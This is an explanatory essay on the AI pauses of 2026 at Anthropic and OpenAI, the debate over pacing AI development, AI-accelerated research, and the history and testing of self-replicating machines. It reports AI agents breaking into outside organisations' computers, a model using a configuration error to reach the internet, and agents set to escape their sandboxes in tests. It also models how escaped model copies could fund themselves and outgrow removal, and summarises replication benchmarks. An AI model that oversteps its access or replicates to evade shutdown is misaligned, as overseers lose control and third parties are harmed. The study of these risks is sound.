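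Amodei now thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His point is reasonable for laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, which he now wants them to do quickly.

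Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The original version also committed the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a commitment to pause with that exception would seldom apply.

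In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. No government imposed the ban, which would not have affected existing products but could have lasted for decades, making it a halt in practice.

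### The incidents of 2026

The appeals became harder to dismiss in the summer of 2026, when companies began to report that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes four such reports. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta reported that its Muse AI had hacked another company. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

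Anthropic later disclosed in its share prospectus that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and that one had accessed an individual's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or work together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of the break-ins has had significant consequences so far, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

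Amodei was more worried about what could happen next. In his essay of 12 September, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A sceptic could answer that people caused some of these incidents by leaving a test environment connected to the internet, and that the remedy is better engineering. Alberto thinks uncontrollable technology and careless companies are both reasons to worry, so the cause hardly matters here.

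Pressure also came from inside the companies. Employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay links to it, and its title became the name for his proposal. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that, in Alberto's view, made safety a mainstream concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had been discussing pacing for weeks, and he agreed to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had.

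Musk endorsed Amodei's essay too, but according to Outlook India he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay products while companies continued to develop more advanced systems internally, so it is not pacing in Amodei's sense. The chief executives therefore agreed on less than the headlines suggested.

### What OpenAI stopped

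After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The suspension lasted about two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Six days after that run restarted, the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

The September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, unusually, also stopped running them internally, including for its own research. It then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier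 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders who believed that a leading developer was still pausing were wrong. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards on its products, but according to The Straits Times, neither group had verified the fixes.

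On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found the new model more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

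### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei says the company decided to require better security and alignment (a match between a model's behaviour and what people intend) than it had at the time. He puts the delay at six weeks or more, says that no incident prompted it, and promises to extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The policy of 2023 would have required almost exactly this, but Anthropic has now chosen to delay and can choose differently next time.

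Anthropic adopted a 14-day rule, which keeps staff from using a new frontier model to improve future ones but exempts safety work. General release of new frontier models is on hold until the company gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to protect the weights of its most sensitive models. The staff transfers may slow Anthropic more than delaying the model to January does, because people who work on security are not making the next model more capable.

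| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its reinforcement learning | About two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | A successor to GPT-6 Astra | Two to seven weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

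### Whether the field slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and about 16 between the last two. The rise did not visibly slow after the letter of 2023 or the statement of 2025.

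A flat stretch in the index would not prove that companies had held back, either. No rival clearly surpassed GPT-4 for about a year after its release, twice as long as the pause the letter had asked for, but other companies kept training models during that time and were still catching up.

The pauses of 2026 are too short for the index to detect. At about 15 points a year, six weeks are worth

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

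By the same calculation, OpenAI's 11 days in September come to about 0.5 points. For comparison, two editions of Epoch's table differ by 0.4 points on the score of a single model, o1. Anthropic could lose at most 1.7 points at that rate, because its researchers are still running small experiments and improving existing models. If Lifland is right that postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the loss is closer to 0.1 points.

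That loss is also for one company only. The frontier score is the score of the best model from any developer, so it drops below trend only if no other developer makes up the loss. GPT-6 Astra also appeared before the September pause, and the effect of Anthropic's delay can't show up until the company releases the postponed model, which it has not yet begun to train.

Anthropic had also been speeding up before it slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company's scores on the index since October 2025 also show the doubling of speed that METR found. A year at double speed produces as much progress as two years at the old speed, and a six-week delay removes at most 12 weeks of progress at the old speed.

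Other developers kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. In August, the month of OpenAI's first pause, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times, and Bloomberg reported an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, also held something back. It said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety.

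If the leading AI developers slowed down, their followers might slow too, because they learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the United States. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and use the same training environments more cheaply. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of material to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people usually think. This only works if the American leaders slow down together, because if Anthropic slowed alone, its followers could learn from OpenAI and Google.

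### The charge of self-interest

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post on Tech Trenches, gives the fullest case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. The essay of 30 November says that an evaluator could judge which experiments count as safety work, but it does not say that anyone checks whether the company keeps to the 14 days.

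The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October had already disclosed the delay of more than a month. It was one item in about 94 pages of risks, with a warning that pauses could reduce revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. The prospectus attributed the delay to the need to protect weights from theft, a precaution any company with valuable secrets might want to take. Amodei's essay added alignment as a reason 11 days after the listing.

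Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches observes that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 coincided with a launch or a financing event, but concedes that this does not prove the timing was planned. With so many launches in a year, some overlap is likely by chance.

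Karpf objects to letting a company lead on restraint while it tells investors that it could sell into a market worth $30 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, fears that regulating frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed law would spare small companies at first, since it covers only those at or near the frontier. But a challenger would face the costs of tests, evaluators and waiting periods just as it caught up, and would have much less money than Anthropic to cover them.

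Anthropic's prospectus may be the strongest evidence for the critics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic is telling investors it will not pace its development alone, except by admitting evaluators. On his reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan has a strong commercial reason to end any pause early.

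The defenders point out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on other work anyway. Others answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause and that Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for a very small gain, and they pointed to the transferred researchers. These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they do not show that the delay is longer than the gap Anthropic would have left between training runs anyway.

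Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. He also argues that good practice spreads through competition for staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

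A LessWrong commenter offers a different defence, this one of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds advanced AI first, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping would make the world less safe. The calculation is correct, but any developer that considers itself the most careful can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The argument is also not a reason to refuse a joint pause.

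Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is not clear evidence that investors rewarded restraint. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic can gain from restraint and still be right that it is needed. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to check the company's dates and definitions, but not to reject a slowdown, which many people with no shares in Anthropic had asked for earlier.

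### The view that these steps are far too small

Other critics accept that Anthropic is sincere but think its measures are too small. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his later proposals against that aim, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait before new models are used in research delays superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress delays it by 126 days, or about four months. Delaying it by a full year would require a wait of nearly six months if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, and probably longer, since each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

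Waiting achieves so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As a simple estimate, suppose AI doubles the speed of research every year. With a 60-day wait, researchers always use models 60 days older than the best ones, so they work at 2^(−60/365), or about 89%, of the speed they would otherwise reach. Over a year they lose about 39 days, compared with about 10 for a 14-day wait. The losses grow if AI's contribution accelerates, which is partly why the detailed model gives larger figures.

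Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. They therefore call for an immediate pause, which would also show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would have American companies resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. They still welcome the 14-day rule as practice for longer waits.

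This disagreement is mostly about how long it takes to learn to control very capable systems. Anthropic's measures are a small but useful fraction of what is needed if two more years of research would be enough, but they hardly matter except as preparation if it takes twenty. Nobody can reliably estimate the time needed, and a company that wants to keep training has reason to prefer a shorter estimate.

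### How a slower field would look

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop despite commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped using its best models internally while competing with Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic postponed its next model in the weeks around its share listing. But each company acted alone, chose its own conditions for resuming and kept most of its business running. The pauses don't show that rivals would stop together, or that any of them would stay paused for long while another took the lead.

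A slowdown of the whole field should eventually appear in the Epoch index. If all frontier developers slowed by a third, from 15 points a year to 10, the best score would be 5 points below trend after a year. That gap is large enough to notice, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of chips or money. The index also depends on which models companies release, so a company could make it look flat by keeping its best model private.

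OpenAI has proposed a measure that could avoid this problem. *AI #197* reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help to pace frontier AI development. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later training steps, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. If every developer also reported perplexity for unreleased models, outsiders could see progress in pretraining before any product appeared. They would still miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and they would need someone to confirm the numbers.

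The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do that. They could also answer the complaint about dates if the companies gave them each training schedule in advance and let them publish when a run was due, when it started and what the computers did in between. An early test comes in January, when Anthropic must either begin pretraining or extend the delay. If it extended the delay while Google or OpenAI had a clearly better model, it would be accepting a competitive disadvantage that is hard to explain as marketing.

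## From machines that perform tasks to machines that reproduce

One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Long before there were computers, people expected machines to help produce better machines, and eventually to do so alone. Victorian writers described the idea within a few years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and von Neumann later worked out how a machine could reproduce.

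### From Butler to Wiener

Samuel Butler read Darwin soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", which Taylor and Dorin (2018) discuss in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. Butler thought machines were improving much faster than plants or animals ever had, and that people were creating their own successors. At first machines would depend on people to feed, repair and breed them, so they would probably treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. But he also imagined a time when machines would have their own reproductive organs.

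Butler argued in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), that machines can reproduce collectively, even though no steam engine has ever given birth to another. Some plants need a bee to pollinate them, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. Similarly, other machines help to make almost every machine, and people do the rest because they profit from it. This describes modern chips quite well, since engineers design them with software that runs on earlier chips.

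The young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, went further in about 1867 by describing a machine of wheels and bands that could learn from experience and might make others like itself. Small accidents would make the descendants differ, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would keep running longest. This is natural selection applied to learning machines. Few people knew of the idea because the paper did not appear in print until 1994.

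Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion without relying on reproduction. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it through experience. He expected thinking machines to soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, machines would probably take control, as in *Erewhon*.

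Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed both learning and reproduction in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). His example of learning was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which became good enough to beat Samuel. For reproduction, he described an electrical device that sends the same random signals through an unknown machine and an adjustable one, then adjusts the second until its responses match those of the first. The copy does the same work as the original, though it may look nothing like it. Distillation reproduces an AI model's behaviour in much the same way, by training another model to match its outputs.

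### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Wiener's device copies what a machine does. Von Neumann asked how a machine could build another complete machine that could itself reproduce, and worked out a design in lectures in the late 1940s.

The difficulty is that a machine that builds its offspring from a plan must also give the offspring a plan, or the line ends there. If the plan had to include a drawing of itself, that drawing would have to include a smaller drawing, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use the same description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

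- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

To reproduce the machine, the controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. It then gives the description to the copier, which makes a duplicate. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. The description doesn't have to include a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, like a photocopier.

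This also explains how such machines could evolve. If the constructor fits a part badly, only that offspring is defective, because its own offspring will be built from a correct description. If the copier makes a mistake, the first offspring has a normal body but carries an altered description, which it uses to build the next generation and passes on to it. Most errors in the description of the constructor, copier or controller would leave the line unable to reproduce. But a description can also include extra equipment, such as a better arm for gathering parts, and an error there can change how well the machine works while still letting it reproduce. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953.

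An AI model's weights are like the description in von Neumann's machine, and any computer can act as the copier. The constructor is much larger, because making the computer that runs the weights takes the whole chip industry. A model that copied itself would therefore resemble a virus, which carries its own description but uses a cell's machinery. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copies of a model, unlike copies of von Neumann's machine, would hardly ever mutate by accident. New variants would come mostly from further training, by developers or by the model itself.

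### Six stages

The table divides the expected path into stages. The last column is a rough judgment of late 2026.

| Stage | Condition for entering it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performs one task | Its behaviour comes from data or experience | Long reached |
| Learns many tasks | One model handles work that nobody trained it for specifically | Reached |
| Carries out long projects | It works for hours and corrects its own mistakes | Partly reached, mostly in software |
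| Helps to build its successors | Its work makes the next model arrive sooner | Begun, with people in charge |
| Runs and pays for its own copies | It obtains weights, money and computing power, and replaces copies that people shut down | Some of the skills, in tests |
| Reproduces its hardware | It controls every step from raw materials to a working computer | Only with a great deal of human work |

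A machine can go through the stages out of order. The Morris worm, a short program that a student released in 1988, copied itself onto thousands of computers without learning anything. The stages are more worrying in combination, because a system that can copy itself and carry out long projects could find new ways to pay for its copies when the old ways stopped working.

People often confuse copying, autonomous replication, self-improvement and self-reproduction. Copying is only duplicating a file, which a company does whenever it serves more customers. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains resources and runs further copies of itself without human help. Self-improvement makes a system more capable and can happen inside one company without any copies escaping. Self-reproduction means making new working machines, including the hardware. The first three call for different defences,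 and nobody yet needs one against self-reproduction. Securing the weights prevents unauthorised copying, and cutting off money and computing power hinders autonomous replication. A company can stop self-improvement by stopping the research project, as long as people still control its computers.

### How a population of copies could grow

Suppose that a copy of some model earns $1,200 a month by selling its work online. It costs $1,000 a month to run, and starting another copy also costs $1,000. Each copy then saves $200 a month, enough for 0.2 new copies. If companies and police remove a share d of the copies each month, the population is multiplied every month by

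1 + (1,200 − 1,000)/1,000 − d = 1.2 − d.

The population grows if they remove less than 20% of it a month and shrinks if they remove more.

| Removed each month | Monthly change | 100 copies after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5% | About 29 |
| 20% | None | 100 |
| 10% | +10% | About 985 |

At 10% removal, the population doubles in about seven months. A fairly small improvement in the success rate of the people hunting the copies would make the population shrink, so they would not have to find every copy.

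Small changes in costs or earnings matter just as much. If running costs fell to $900, each copy would add 0.3 copies a month, and removing 25% would no longer stop growth. If competition pushed earnings down to $1,100, removing 10% would be enough. Competition is likely, because an ordinary AI company can sell the same work legally, with cheaper computing power and a bank account in its own name. A copy on a hijacked computer would pay no rent and could add 1.2 copies a month, though the computer's owners might notice and remove it sooner.

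These are averages, and a single escaped copy could easily do worse. It needs five months to save $1,000. If the risk of removal is 10% each month, its chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the monthly risk is 25%, the chance falls to about 24%.

### What tests of replication have found

The best-known claim that AI can already replicate came from Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), they tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, ten times each. They counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy of the model was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine times. In 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded, some small enough to run on a personal computer.

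Critics object that this is a low bar for crossing a red line. The models could read their own weights, which their developers had published, and had a computer able to run a second copy. They did not have to steal anything, earn money, rent a machine under a false identity or survive attempts to remove them. The experiments show that copying is no longer a technical obstacle for an open-weight model, but give little information about whether its copies could spread.

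RepliBench, from Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, covers more of the process. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, running a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The institute ran the tests in controlled environments and scored a model on whether it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did poorly at passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of replication.

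Success rates on such tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% for two models in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute also judged that an attempt to replicate would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try spontaneously.

One reason for the caution is that replication requires every component. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). A real model could often retry a failed step, which would raise its chances, but a failed theft or payment might alert the people guarding the weights. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents can get into computers outside their tests, which is one way to obtain computing power. Staying on those computers and supporting more copies would be considerably harder.

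### How much AI helps to build AI

The evidence that AI helps to build its successors is stronger, but the measurements seem to vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as earlier. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that Claude's success rate on the hardest, least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. On a test of speeding up training code, a model from May 2025 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it run about 52 times as fast. No outsider had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

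Experiments on programmers have found much smaller gains. METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used early-2025 AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and the interval again included no saving. METR warns that the later study may have missed the largest gains because some developers and tasks dropped out.

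Employees' own estimates are much higher. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. For the later Mythos model, the average was four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely, and Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood put the true gain at about 1.6 times.

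By October, the average gain that staff reported had reached about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company equally.

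Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI leads. Its automation index, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising. The index relies on ratings by Claude models, which is an obvious weakness. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated the trend to Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027 and almost all of it by the end of that year. But the index covers only half a year, and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

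### From fewer than two to about two

In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in that month's system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. It later estimated about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's estimate in November was about twice the earlier pace.

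METR's public case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This exceeds the Haiku figure mainly because METR included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old pace.

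The result also depends on how the evaluators analyse the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

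METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was less sure how much AI had contributed, and Anthropic's redactions make that part hard for readers to check. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

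### How the measures fit together

Automating a large share of work can produce a fairly small increase in speed. Suppose Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly but gave no help with the rest. The rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the company would work only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with research that people lead, or lower, because the work Claude leads takes time.

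Researchers also need computing power, both to train models and to test ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to work out how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Suppose that better algorithms normally supply two-thirds of AI progress and more training compute supplies one-third. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve at

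(2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 2.5

times the old rate for total progress to double. If the two sources normally contribute half each, the answer is 3 times.

Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, both matter equally and the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must therefore increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress becomes 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks sustaining the faster pace may by now require about 10 times as much labour.

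If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, the same formulas imply that Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain in labour would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2, while the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October would multiply it by about 2.6. A doubling falls between these results. This agreement is suggestive, but it depends on the assumed shares, and if experiment compute matters more than labour, even very large gains in labour would speed up progress less.

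Measurements also use different baselines. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, compared with the fastest extended progress the company made without significant help from AI. METR's baseline was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than 2 times and said its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed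 the threshold.

Zinner also reports two statements from November that seem to conflict. On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it said in an amended share prospectus that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements can both be true because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, since the prospectus does not identify the future models or state how much faster Anthropic expects them to make its research.

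AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially by the autumn of 2026, and a doubling of its pace is plausible but unproven. People still ran the process. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of this, according to KSL. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The assessment covers only one company, so it does not show that the whole field sped up by the same amount.

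### Why hardware comes last

A model can help write its successor in a data centre that people built. Reproducing the data centre is much harder because the real world has no free supply of advanced chips, whereas von Neumann's constructor could take finished parts from its surroundings.

Printing the finest patterns on such chips takes a lithography machine with more than 100,000 parts, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. A modern chip plant also needs ultra-pure chemicals, very clean air and steady power, and it can cost $20 billion and take three years or more to build. Each of these supplies depends on its own factories, which depend on other factories, and so on down to the mines. Technicians learned much of the necessary knowledge through practice and never wrote it down, so an AI could not learn it by reading.

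Engineers call a system closed if it can make everything it needs for a copy of itself. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would start as a 100-ton seed and build a copy of itself in about a year. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, the group expected such a factory to reach 90–96% closure fairly early. The remaining 4–10%, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth.

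Growth would still depend on that small share. Each copy would need 4 to 10 tons of imported parts. Starting from one factory, ten annual doublings would add 1,023 more and require roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tons of these parts. Whoever supplied them could stop the expansion by not sending them. Machines on Earth would face the same limit if they could make their own frames, motors and buildings but had to buy chips. RepRap, a 3D printer intended to copy itself, is a small-scale example. In 2008 one RepRap printed the plastic parts for another, but people supplied the motors and electronics and assembled it.

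Robots would also have to take over the manual work of building, repairing and improvising. They already do well in factories, where engineers arrange the work to suit them. Fitting pipes in an unfinished building is harder because every job is slightly different. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that current methods will give humanoid robots human dexterity, partly because developers train them largely on video and have little data about touch.

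Estimates of how soon machines could reproduce without human labour differ mainly because researchers disagree about whether very capable AI would quickly remove these obstacles. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expect that once AI can do all mental work, it will begin by directing human workers. Fully automated factories would follow and could, with current physical technology, reproduce about once a year. That estimate starts from the arrival of such AI, so it is not a forecast for the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations, safety rules and people's habits change slowly even when a method works.

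Present construction times favour the slower view at first. If factories could make robots in months but a chip plant still took three years to build, the supply of chips would soon limit the production of robots. Better AI might shorten the design and planning of a plant, but concrete would still have to set and lithography machines would have to be built one at a time. A faster path would probably require much simpler ways to make computers, and nobody has these at an industrial scale.

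An AI system that earned money could begin to reproduce long before any factory runs without people. It could buy chips or rent computers as a company does, and the people who made them might not know or care who the customer was. That would be close to the reproduction Butler described in 1872, in which people build machines because it is profitable.

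## How people and learning machines change each other

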